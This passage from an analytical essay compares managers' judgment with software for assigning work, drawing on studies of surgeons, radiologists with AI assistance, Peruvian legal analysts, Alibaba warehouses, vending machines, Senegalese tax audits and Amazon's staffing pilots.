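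Even a real expert is usually expert in only some parts of the job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The performance gap between task types therefore also appears within one person. Both experts and observers find it hard to see where the skill stops, which is another reason to keep separate estimates for each kind of work.

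Kahneman and Klein also agree on where formulas should outperform people. One area is work with weak and noisy cues, where people miss faint regularities or apply them inconsistently. The other is work so predictable that people err mainly through lapses of attention. A wide middle range remains, and the two conditions do not determine exactly where it begins. Kahneman and Klein concede that the validity of an environment can be hard to determine, and cite a study of political forecasters that took 15 years.

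Klein and Kahneman also used different standards for expertise. Klein's field often identifies experts by asking their colleagues, while Kahneman's compares them with the best available formula. A clinician can easily be better than every novice and worse than the formula. A firm deciding which person to send needs to compare people with each other, while the comparison with the formula matters if the software could do the task itself.

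### Fire, control rooms, diagnosis and parcels

Kahneman and Klein judge firefighting and medicine to be fairly valid environments. They do not discuss control rooms or parcel picking (collecting items from warehouse shelves to fill orders), but the same two conditions apply there.

| Work | Do the cues predict outcomes? | Is there practice with prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire command | Mostly, because fire and buildings behave in regular ways | Yes for ordinary fires, very little for unusual ones |
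| Control rooms | Mostly, if the instruments work | Yes for routine adjustments, seldom for upsets |
| Diagnosis | For some diseases much better than for others | Only if the doctor learns what happened to the patient |
| Parcel picking | Almost perfectly | Yes, many times an hour |

A veteran commander's sense that a floor is about to give way deserves weight, but their feeling about a burning oil tank deserves much less, as the local chiefs at the pumping station discovered. Control room operators' judgment also deserves more weight in some situations than in others, but an operator may feel equally sure in both.

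Clinicians' skill at diagnosis depends heavily on whether they learn what happened to their patients. The neonatal nurses stayed with their patients and could see whether a suspected disease developed. A doctor in an emergency department who sends someone home may never hear that the patient went to another hospital the next day. The hospital could improve the doctor's intuition, and its own records, by passing on this news.

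Parcel picking meets both conditions so well that a competent newcomer will soon learn nearly everything a veteran knows. Nearly all of what matters also appears in the records, so speed and error rate should be good proxies. The exceptions are faults that surface later. If a picker overlooks a hairline crack in a jar, the customer finds it, and the picker may never learn of the mistake.

The same conditions apply to a supervisor's judgment of her staff. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists personnel selectors among the professionals whose experience does not make them accurate. Selectors usually see little of people after choosing them. A shift supervisor watches the same few people every day and hears quickly when a repair fails, so her opinion of their ordinary work probably deserves more trust than a recruiter's. That advantage probably doesn't extend to judging how a new operator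 would cope with a first serious upset.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

A skilled person may not be equally skilled everywhere. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, tested this on surgeons who perform coronary bypasses, which use a piece of vein or artery to route blood around a blockage near the heart. Their data covered more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995.

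Most of these surgeons were contractors, and in an average three-month period about 30% of them operated at more than one hospital. The nurses, anaesthetists and technicians typically worked for only one. Huckman and Pisano could therefore compare the same surgeon across hospitals at roughly the same time.

Some surgeons take sicker patients, so raw death rates would be unfair. The state agency that supplied the data estimated each patient's risk from recorded facts such as age and kidney failure, and adjusted the rates as follows:

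$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{observed death rate}}{\text{expected death rate}} \times \text{state average}.$$

A surgeon who loses 2% of patients when 4% were expected to die has a risk-adjusted death rate of half the state average. A plant could adjust repair times for difficulty in the same way, but only as far as its records describe the difficulty.

Huckman and Pisano single out one surgeon for the stark difference in his patients' death rates at two hospitals. At the hospital where he did about two-thirds of his operations, 0.7% of his patients died, compared with 6.8% at the other. After adjustment for risk, the second rate was still five times the first.

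Their main analysis estimated how each patient's risk of death depended on the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, both at that hospital and elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in operations at the same hospital was associated with a drop of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, compared with an average predicted risk of 1.8%. A similar increase at other hospitals was associated with a drop of 0.01 points, indistinguishable from zero. The difference remained after they adjusted for the past records of the surgeon and the hospital.

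Surgeons may benefit more from practice at the same hospital than from practice elsewhere because they get to know its staff and equipment. Another possible explanation is influence, since a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may get its best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses as a rough measure of influence, practice at the same hospital still appeared to help, but the difference between its effect and that of practice elsewhere was no longer statistically clear. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006), describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary.

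Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, found more support for the benefit of familiarity. For two heart procedures, Chen measured how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient during the hospital stay. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10% to 14%.

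The study did not randomly assign the Pennsylvania surgeons to hospitals, and a surgeon may have chosen to bring more patients to the hospital where operations went well. Using the previous quarter's numbers only partly solves this problem. The overall effect was also modest: Huckman and Pisano estimated that if every surgeon worked only at their main hospital, about 1,400 patients a year would move and roughly 12 of 598 deaths would be avoided. Some skill also seems to carry over between hospitals, because a surgeon's past record across all hospitals strongly predicted their next results.

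Software that keeps one score per person treats skill as fully portable, because its estimate of how well someone will do a task, $\mu_a(x)$ in the earlier notation, leaves out the site and the team. A company using it to move electricians among four plants to even out their workloads would expect no drop in performance. Separate scores for each plant would show the drop, but each score would be less certain. An electrician with 200 recorded jobs spread evenly over the plants has 50 at each, which doubles the margin of error. The digital skill certificates that Tomašev and colleagues propose would have a similar weakness, since a worker can take a certificate to a new workplace but not the old team.

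Some rotation between sites is useful, because if only one electrician knows a plant, the plant has a problem whenever that person is ill. But the time people spend learning a site benefits their later work there, and a system that reassigns them every week for a small gain in efficiency keeps losing that benefit.

### Which radiologists gain from AI help

Assigning work increasingly includes deciding who should do it with an AI assistant. In a study published in 2024, Yu and colleagues examined how AI assistance affected 140 radiologists across 15 diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and the weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than the stronger ones. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* quotes one of the senior researchers as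 saying that "some are helped while others are hurt by it". These results do not support a general rule of giving the assistant to the least experienced staff.

The data came from an earlier working paper, so the AI tool was already old in 2024. Later studies often do find that the benefit of AI varies with the reader's experience. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, concludes that less experienced readers generally gain the most, which narrows the gap with experts but doesn't close it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) found the same in several studies, but many of the experience groups it compared contained only one reader.

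In a Singapore study of breast-cancer screening, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), AI help raised the share of cancers that junior residents caught from 56.9% to 61.6%. Senior residents rose from 55.4% to 64.1%, and consultants from 68.5% to 70.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The gains followed starting performance more closely than rank, since senior residents started lowest and gained most.

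Very small studies give mixed results on which readers benefit more from AI. In the ultrasound study of transplant patients, the senior radiologists benefited more. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* (2025) had two readers. The one with 26 years' experience improved significantly, while the one with 15 years, who was better to begin with, did not. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of lung-nodule detection, found only one study with separate figures for senior readers, and it warns against concluding from the available numbers that juniors gain more.

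A larger average gain for juniors is compatible with what Yu and colleagues found, because people within each grade can differ so much that grade predicts little about any one person. Measuring starting performance with a single noisy test also exaggerates how much weak readers gain, because someone who happens to have a bad day when reading without the AI will tend to look better next time, with or without help.

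People who revise their judgments more often do not necessarily improve. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), less experienced readers were more inclined to revise their ratings when they had the AI, but readers' consistency with their own earlier scores stayed about the same.

A hospital that wants to know which radiologists the AI helps therefore has to test its own. For a radiologist who catches about 60% of cancers, measuring the AI's effect on that rate to within five percentage points would take roughly 770 cancers read with the AI and another 770 without it. Having the radiologist read the same scans both ways, some weeks apart, would reduce the number considerably.

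## Randomised experiments on who assigns the work

When software takes over assigning work in an organisation, different people get different tasks, workloads may become more even, and workers may put in more or less effort because of who gave them the work. Comparing output before and after the change cannot separate these effects from each other or from whatever else happened that year. A few research teams have addressed this by running experiments inside working organisations. The experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency is the most directly relevant to matching people to tasks.

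### Managers and an algorithm in Peru

The agency's legal analysts work on each sanctioning case from a desk, in three steps: a document that brings charges, a report that assesses responsibility once the firm has replied, and a final decision on liability and any fine. The agency has nine months from notifying the charges before the case expires, and this period can be extended once by three months.

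In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts for about half a year. Team leaders had always divided the cases among analysts, often unevenly, and the agency wanted to try software instead. Ferreira and Cermeño León predicted in their registered plan that the software would raise the share of cases finished on time. It worked as follows:

1. The program sorted the cases by economic sector and gave priority to those that would lapse before the end of the year.
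2. Within each group, it shuffled the cases at random and dealt them out as evenly as possible among the sector's analysts.
3. For each analyst, it picked the most valuable set of cases that would fit into the time available, which mathematicians call a knapsack problem.
4. It put those cases in order and calculated start and end dates for each legal step.
5. It did all this for 100 different shuffles and kept the one with the most cases due to finish by 31 December.

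So the program optimised the timetable, but which analyst got which case was largely random. This experiment therefore compared the managers with something close to the random baseline in the example of the two electricians.

The program first made a list of cases for every analyst, and the researchers then randomly chose, within each sector, which analysts would keep theirs. They deleted the other analysts' lists and asked managers to divide the cases as they saw fit. The final sample had 56 analysts with 833 cases assigned by the program, and 39 analysts with 572 cases assigned by managers. The two groups were similar in age, education and the share who were new, and their cases were about equally complex.

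A second randomisation determined which cases showed the program's suggested completion dates. The dates appeared on 35% of the managers' cases, on every case for 34 of the analysts with the program's lists, and on half the cases for the other 22.

Analysts whose managers assigned the work finished 44.1% of their cases by 31 December, and those with the program's lists finished 37.8%. The 40.4% that Ferreira and Cermeño León describe as the managers' rate is the average for the whole sample in their tables. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

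| Change | Adjusted for sector only | Adjusted for case and analyst characteristics too |
|---|---|---|
| Program assigns instead of managers | −4.3 (−13.1 to +4.5) | −5.0 (−10.1 to +0.1) |
| Case shows a suggested date | +3.9 (−2.4 to +10.2) | +4.4 (−0.3 to +9.1) |

A loss of five percentage points on 833 cases is about 42 cases, or less than one per analyst over four or five months. The researchers found no difference in the size of fines, in how often firms appealed or in how the appeals ended. They could observe these outcomes only in cases that had progressed far enough, so the data are evidence against a large drop in legal quality but could miss a small one.

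### How firm the Peruvian result is

The effect of the program is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and only with the fuller set of adjustments. As a check that suits small samples, the researchers reshuffled the labels "manager" and "program" among analysts 1,000 times and estimated the effect each time. About 7% of the reshuffles produced an effect at least as large as the real one, which is roughly how often chance would produce a gap this big if it made no difference who assigned the cases. A repeat of the experiment would need roughly 200 analysts, twice as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of five points.

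The adjustments are also questionable because they include each analyst's caseload and the month in which the cases arrived, both of which could depend on who assigned the work. A manager who gives extra cases to a fast analyst is using knowledge about that analyst, so adjusting for caseload may remove some of the benefit of that knowledge from the estimate.

Other features of the experiment may have inflated the managers' results. The managers had to find work for only 39 analysts instead of 95, so they had more time to think about each. Ferreira and Cermeño León acknowledge that this could overstate the advantage of leaving assignment to managers. The agency also cancelled seven of the managers' 46 lists before handing them out, but only two of the program's 58. If the cancelled lists would have gone to weak analysts, the managers' results would look better than they should. The remaining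 groups were still alike on everything recorded, which is partly reassuring.

However, the researchers had publicly predicted the opposite result, so they are unlikely to have searched the data for one that favoured managers. The result also doesn't depend on counting cases on 31 December, since the gap grew through the autumn and was widest around the turn of the year.

The experiment makes it more likely than not that the managers have a modest advantage, though I would read it differently if the loss had been 20 points.

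### Whether matching explains the loss

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the loss to the program's failure to match complex cases with experienced analysts, defined as those with more than the median of five years in legal analysis. Under managers, an experienced analyst's cases were 15.3 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced analyst's. Under the program, the difference was 3.0 points, indistinguishable from zero. The program's lists lowered timely completion by about 9.5 points on complex cases and by less than one point on the rest.

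The second finding is shaky. The difference between complex and simpler cases is significant only at the 10% level, and it is smaller and not significant in a slightly different analysis in the appendix.

A bigger difficulty is that the managers did not move many cases. Suppose experienced and less experienced analysts each handle 50 out of a hundred cases. The experienced group then gets between seven and eight more of the complex cases than the other group when managers assign the work, and one or two more when the program does. To get from the program's pattern to the managers', about three complex cases would have to go to experienced analysts in exchange for simpler ones.

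The benefit of a swap depends on how much better experienced analysts perform than less experienced ones on each type of task. If experienced analysts were 20 points more likely to finish a complex case on time and no better on simpler ones, three swaps would add 0.6 completed cases per hundred. To add five, each swap would have to produce about 1.6 more completions from the two cases involved, which is not believable when analysts finish only four cases in ten. Experience had no clear relationship with timely completion once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

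By this arithmetic, probably only a small part of the loss comes from the software ignoring the years of experience on file. The rest may come from losing what managers know about their analysts that isn't on file. But managers may also have followed up more closely on lists they had drawn up themselves, and some of the gap may be luck. Adding a third group, for whom the software sends complex cases to experienced analysts, would help separate the effect of managers' knowledge from that of the information the agency already had on record.

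The agency tried the program partly to even out workloads, but the researchers found no benefit from doing so. The program did no better in teams with unequal caseloads, and the share of cases those teams finished on time was 17 percentage points higher than in other teams. The experiment didn't randomise how unequal caseloads were, so this doesn't prove that inequality helps. The difference would make sense if managers gave more work to people who finished it quickly.

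### What the suggested dates did

Showing a date on a case is easy, and it appears to have helped about as much as the program's assignments hurt. Among cases on the same analyst's list, a date raised timely completion by 5.3 points when managers had assigned the cases and by 0.5 points when the program had. Chance could easily produce a difference that large, so it is premature for Ferreira and Cermeño León to conclude that the dates worked only when managers had assigned the cases.

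Analysts might also do the dated cases first and leave the others, which would not raise the total. The best test uses the analysts who got their lists from the program, because they were randomly assigned to see dates on all or half of their cases. Those who saw more dates did not clearly finish more cases overall. Among analysts whose managers assigned the cases, those with a larger share of dated cases did finish more, but the managers may have given those cases to their better analysts.

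### When only the messenger changes

The Peruvian analysts may have worked differently because a program had made their lists, regardless of what was on them. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) isolated this kind of reaction among pickers in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba.

For 15 days, half the pickers scanned a bar code to get each list of items to collect, and believed an algorithm was distributing the work. The other half got their lists from a person. According to Olin Business School, where some of the researchers worked, that person was secretly following the same algorithm, so neither group's lists were easier or better suited to the workers.

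Workers who thought an algorithm assigned their work rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference. They also picked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The gain lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers gave similar results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the largest gains came from pickers who cared most about fairness, which supports the idea that perceived fairness raised productivity. It also notes that the first experiment had only 50 workers.

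The gain doesn't show whether software is better at choosing who does what, because the rule for choosing was identical. Bai makes much the same point in Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, attributing the benefit to workers' belief that the procedure is fair. If a warehouse replaced a supervisor with software and output rose by a sixth, its managers could easily credit better matching even though the matching hadn't improved.

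Before the experiment, pickers took printed lists from a pile on a table. Both assignment methods in the experiment were new to them, and no group kept using the pile. The algorithm may have made people work faster, or the arrival of a person who appeared to be choosing their work may have made them slower. A warehouse that already has a trusted supervisor might see a smaller difference.

Participants in later experiments with AI managers were less enthusiastic. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people performed much the same under an AI manager as under a human one and found the two about equally fair. In another set of five studies, some of which used a manager built on the language model GPT-3, people under algorithmic management reported lower status and more negative emotions. Those managers gave instructions and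 feedback, which is more personal than handing out lists of groceries or clothes. Pickers might well welcome impartial software that hands out their lists but resent it if it also gave them instructions and feedback.

The five-point loss in Peru may therefore combine the effect of poorer matching with the effect of how the analysts felt about the program, and the experiment did not separate the two. Poorer matching did more than five points of damage if the analysts worked harder because they thought the program fair, and less if they resented it.

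### Packers who choose a different box

Software can also tell workers how to do a task, though they can ignore the instructions. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what sequence to pack the items. Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for about 5.8% of packages, usually by using a larger box.

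Such overrides have two sources. In what the researchers call information deviations, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a coat folds up smaller than its listed measurements. In complexity deviations, the packer is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. A packer might use a bigger box, for instance, because fitting nine items into a tight one is difficult.

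Only the first kind is evidence of expertise, but both look the same in a log that records only the prescribed box and the box used. Overall, the overrides increased packing time. Rewarding or punishing all of them would be a mistake, as it would be with the nuclear operators' workarounds.

To tell which overrides reflect expertise, the firm needs to know their results as well as the packer's choices. If a packer's overrides usually lead to a smaller box or a quicker job than the instruction does on similar orders, the packer is probably using expertise. If they lead only to larger boxes, the instruction was probably too fiddly. The comparison requires similar orders on which the packer, or someone comparable, followed the instruction.

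*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* used a model to predict which packages would make packers switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. A two-week experiment in 2018, covering 782,360 packages and 757 workers, applied the new algorithm to randomly chosen orders. On the targeted packages, the rate of switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

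The improvement came from writing instructions that people would follow. The algorithm did not have to learn what the better packers knew, and packers still switched boxes on almost a quarter of the targeted packages. The experiment shows that overrides contain useful information even when they don't reflect expertise, because where many workers depart from the plan, it is often hard to carry out.

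### Vending machines in Tokyo and China

Two experiments with vending-machine companies tested what happens when workers can reject the software's choices. For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi worked with a company that sells drinks from machines around Tokyo. Each week, the algorithm chose the products for every machine in an area, then used that week's sales to update its estimates (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2023). In simulations, it increased revenue.

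In the field, workers were reluctant to take its advice, although the company paid them to raise sales. The main reason they gave, according to HKUST (2022), was the extra work of changing a machine's products. The simulation had not accounted for the workers' effort.

Workers followed the advice more readily once the algorithm took account of their own sales forecasts. This could mean that the forecasts contained local knowledge that improved the advice, or equally that people prefer advice they have had a hand in. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports that the effects on sales were largely similar to the effects on which products went into the machines, so getting workers to act on the advice mattered for revenue too. Workers who adopted the advice avoided using it for busy machines and concentrated on those with volatile sales, where their own sense of what would sell was presumably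 least reliable. Kawaguchi did not randomise the comparisons behind this last pattern.

In a more recent experiment, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much freedom workers should have to change an AI's decisions. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* describes the experiment, which they ran with a Chinese company that has more than 59,000 machines and uses AI to decide how much of each product to restock. They randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. One group could not change the AI's quantities, another could change them freely, and the third could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

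| Policy | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No loss |

Workers removed stock that would have sold when they could make as many reductions as they wanted. Limiting them to two reductions led them to choose better products, and the company kept about two-thirds of the saving in stock without losing sales. Zhao and colleagues found the largest gains among experienced workers.

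This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that experienced people know things an algorithm lacks. It also suggests why earlier comparisons often failed to find such evidence. The same worker can make good overrides, based on something they have seen at the machine, and poor ones, based on habit or a passing impression. Without a limit, the poor overrides can cancel out the good ones. A cap makes the worker choose which overrides to make, so the company does not need to know in advance who its experts are or what they know.

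The right limit will differ between jobs. Two reductions per machine suited inexpensive products, where a mistaken reduction meant a few lost sales. A limit of two objections per shift would not suit a control room operator. A similar limit might work for decisions that managers make in bulk, such as moving a few people each week from where a program has assigned them, but none of these experiments tested that.

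### Tax inspectors and a risk score in Senegal

Assigning work also includes deciding which jobs are worth doing. Senegal's tax inspectors traditionally chose which firms to audit. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared the inspectors' choices with selections based on a risk score, in an experiment covering about half of the audit programme in the participating tax offices.

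*How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account, describes the design. Teams of inspectors carried out full audits on firms' premises. The tax offices chose half of these firms, and the other half were selected by score. Individual inspectors carried out desk audits from their offices. Each inspector chose 45% of her desk audits, another 45% were selected by score, and the remaining 10% were selected at random.

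The score combined two measures. One compared a firm's tax declarations with what others had reported about it, such as customs records and payments from the state. The other measured how far the firm's declarations differed from those of similar firms. The researchers used a simple formula that inspectors could understand, partly because they had too few past audit results to train a more complex model.

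Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm had chosen. Those audits detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have increased detected evasion only moderately, so the formula's simplicity does not seem to be the main problem.

The estimated effect has changed considerably between versions of the study. In 2022, inspectors were only four percentage points less likely to start cases selected by the score, and the sums they demanded from firms were statistically equivalent under the two methods. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer also reported that the evasion detected was similar, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. The first version of the 2025 abstract, from Bachas and colleagues, put the shortfall at 89%, which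 a revision reduced to 47%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. This rules out an error between the data and the published numbers, but doesn't show which way of analysing the data is best. In every version, inspectors were more likely to carry out the audits they had chosen themselves.

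That makes the rest harder to interpret. Inspectors did the audits under both methods, and neither their pay nor their careers depended on working equally hard on the cases the score chose. If an inspector neglects a case because a computer chose it, the evasion goes undetected even if the computer was right. The inspectors also chose larger firms, with reported revenues 50% to 80% higher on average, and a large firm that evades tax usually owes more.

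In the 2022 results, however, audits selected by the score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion among firms for which the tax office had outside data, and less likely among firms for which it had none. Reluctance cannot easily explain this difference. The office had outside data for only about 28% of taxpayers. The inspectors' knowledge therefore seems to have been most useful where the records were thin, as one would expect if it was soft information about firms.

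The researchers also tested whether inspectors would do better with more data. For some randomly chosen desk audits, they gave the inspector the main risks flagged by the score and the detailed outside records. This made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase the amount they recovered.

Another study in Senegal had the opposite result. The state was building a register of properties to tax, and Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared an algorithm's valuations with those of officials using their own judgment. The algorithm did better. A World Bank article on the research explains that officials undervalued the property of the richest owners. Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge rather than bribery. Taxpayers who faced the same bill did not mind whether an algorithm had set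 it.

The two results are less contradictory than they look under Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. An inspector who audits firms year after year has a chance to learn which ones are hiding something, since she eventually finds out from an audit whether she was right, while an official who estimates the value of a stranger's house may never find out.

### Where the experiments agree

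Human judgment helped mainly where people had handled similar cases before and the software lacked relevant facts. This was true of the Senegalese audits of firms without outside data and of the experienced vending workers in China, and it may be true of Peru if the loss there is real. Where outside data was available or officials knew little, the software did at least as well as people. A manager's claim to know better than the software is therefore more credible if she can point to similar cases that she handled and whose outcomes she learned.

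The experiments also show that letting people depart from the software does not by itself make good use of what they know. Alibaba's packers mostly slowed the work when they changed boxes, and the Chinese vending workers lost sales until the company limited their changes. In both companies, the workers' changes reflected useful knowledge but also effort-saving and error. The same may be true of Peru's managers, whose average result could combine some excellent assignments with some bad ones.

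Software also tended to perform worse in use than it was designed to, because people had to act on its output and often didn't. Vending workers in Tokyo left much of its advice unused, inspectors in Senegal put off the audits it selected, and Alibaba's packers used bigger boxes than the software recommended. The pickers who liked the algorithm are the exception, but it gave them no instructions that they could have disobeyed. An organisation that evaluates an assignment system on past data will miss this loss.

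These studies provide much less evidence on the value of matching. The Peru experiment was the only one in which the choice between managers and software changed who got which task. In the Alibaba picking experiment the rule was the same for everyone, and the other studies compared ways of choosing boxes, products, firms or property values. The best experimental estimate of what an organisation loses when a program replaces managers who know their staff therefore comes from 95 analysts in one agency, during an unusually busy half-year, with a program that assigned cases at random. The registered manufacturing trial by Chen, Chen and Lin is designed to make the comparison that could not be made in Peru.

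## Warehouse systems in use

None of these experiments took place at Amazon, which uses software to direct far more workers. Outsiders know about staffing decisions in its warehouses mainly from leaked documents, the company's replies, a Senate inquiry and interviews with workers. This evidence cannot produce an estimate like the five-point loss in Peru, but it includes cases where managers disagreed with the software's decisions in their everyday work, outside any experiment.

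### Recalculating who is needed where

In June 2026, Business Insider reported on internal planning documents for Full Facility Load Balancing, a system Amazon was testing. According to AI Brief's summary of the report, *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the software forecasts package volumes, recalculates about every three minutes how many people each part of the building needs, and recommends moving workers between roles. *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, adds that the pilot targeted the loading of packages into outbound carts. Amazon aimed to extend the system within the year to every North American fulfilment centre that uses robots.

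The documents projected annual savings of about $193 million and nearly 7 million hours of labour, figures that Amazon disputes. That is about $28 an hour, a plausible cost for warehouse work, so the dollar figure is probably the hours removed multiplied by their hourly cost. If so, it includes no gain from giving each job to the person who does it best. The projected savings also depend on the warehouses managing without those hours, which some of their managers doubted they could do.

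Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that Amazon's managers once planned staffing with spreadsheets and intuition. From about 2014, the company flew the people who made these spreadsheets to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. In Collins's terms, this was relational tacit knowledge, which can be made explicit.

In spring 2019, executives told managers at a warehouse near Seattle to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which refreshed every 15 minutes, and step in only if they saw something go wrong. At first the program overreacted to modest shifts in demand, sending people to new stations and back a couple of hours later. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, found this hard to accept because he thought his team would have done better. The program improved with time.

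### What the managers objected to

A second Business Insider report, in July 2026, drew on internal documents and on Slack messages from earlier in the year. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes managers who ignored the new software's recommendations, asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls, or found other ways around them. Amazon had also begun testing enforcement, which holds managers to the software's recommendations. Soon after the first test began, one warehouse manager told the team to turn it off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend it.

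Managers complained that the software cut staff after a brief dip in volume, took people away from urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers. While different systems synchronised, some workers could not accept new tasks. One manager blamed the automatic moves for packages that kept circulating through the building.

These complaints are about current conditions in the warehouse, not the abilities of the people working there. For example, a manager might know that volume has dropped only because a truck is late, and that the packages will arrive in ten minutes. A better data feed could supply some of this soft information about the work.

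Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a Slack message in which one manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds. The message mentions only age, height and weight, which are proxies themselves, though the manager may have watched both of them work for months. An employer that assigned work by age would also risk breaking discrimination law. If Henry is better at the job, his results would be a fairer reason to give it to him, provided someone records them.

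### Amazon's reply

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the story was wrong. The company said it was testing the technology at a small number of US warehouses to help managers adjust staffing as package volumes changed. It said the software gave managers better information but left the final decisions to them. Amazon said it would use test results and employees' feedback to refine the system before any wider rollout, and that its rollout plans could change. It also said it was inappropriate to draw broad conclusions from an early trial because the logic needed time and repeated testing.

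Responding to the documents, Amazon said that some of the quoted views came from an early planning paper, which recorded isolated observations from the pilot and did not describe the current system. It said that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that the Slack channel contained only a few managers and existed to collect constructive criticism. The company called the projected savings inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not real productivity. It said it wanted the tools to make staffing more consistent, not to replace managers' judgment. Amazon describes other warehouse AI in similar terms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), an article on the company's news site, presents Project Eluna as a model that helps operators make better-informed decisions.

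The reply and the documents can both be accurate, since managers may have the final say during the pilot even though its planners want to take that authority away. One planning document contained the sentence "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", and the measures of success for that year included fewer manual changes to staffing.

The leaked material is good evidence of what some planners wanted and what some managers complained about, but not of how often managers overrode the software or whether packages moved faster when they did. Amazon had objected to a different leak in October 2025, saying the documents reflected one team's perspective (The Washington Times, 2025). That could be true here as well, but the wish for less human intervention also appears outside the leaked draft. In his public profile on *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, Jatin Kamnani, an Amazon engineer, describes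 a labour-planning platform that serves more than 100 sorting centres and is moving them towards "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

### Two readings of an override

A manager who refuses to release a worker may know that the area is about to get busy, or may be hoarding staff because an area with spare people rarely falls behind. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers distrusted recommendations that seemed to threaten their area's productivity and often used loopholes to add staff hours. Amazon's documents also describe overstaffing and "hidden hours", which managers concealed by editing time records.

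*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, provides separate evidence of hidden hours. One worker explained that managers hide hours to protect their throughput per hour, the volume of work divided by hours. If an area handles 10,000 packages in 100 hours, the manager can raise its throughput from 100 packages an hour to 111 by charging ten of those hours to another activity.

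Hidden hours could also make staffing software less accurate. A program that learned from the edited record would allow 90 hours for the next 10,000 packages, although the work takes 100. The manager would then be right to override the program, but only because of the earlier false entry.

A count of overrides cannot distinguish managers who use their knowledge from managers who hoard staff. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations to take a person out of an area, and in 20 cases the area will soon need that person. Two managers each override 20 recommendations. The first has soft information and catches 16 of the 20 mistakes, while the second holds on to people more or less at random and catches four.

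| | Informed manager | Hoarding manager | Full enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Times the area ends up short | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| People kept without need | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Total mistakes | 8 | 32 | 20 |

Enforcing the recommendations leads to fewer mistakes than the second manager makes, but more than the first. If a warehouse has equal numbers of both, it averages 20 mistakes per hundred recommendations with or without enforcement. Anyone who compared only the totals from a pilot would conclude that managers' judgment made no difference. The comparison also treats a shortage and a spare person as equally bad. If a shortage is worse, because late packages miss their truck, informed managers become more valuable and some hoarding becomes easier to justify.

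### What enforcement would do to the evidence

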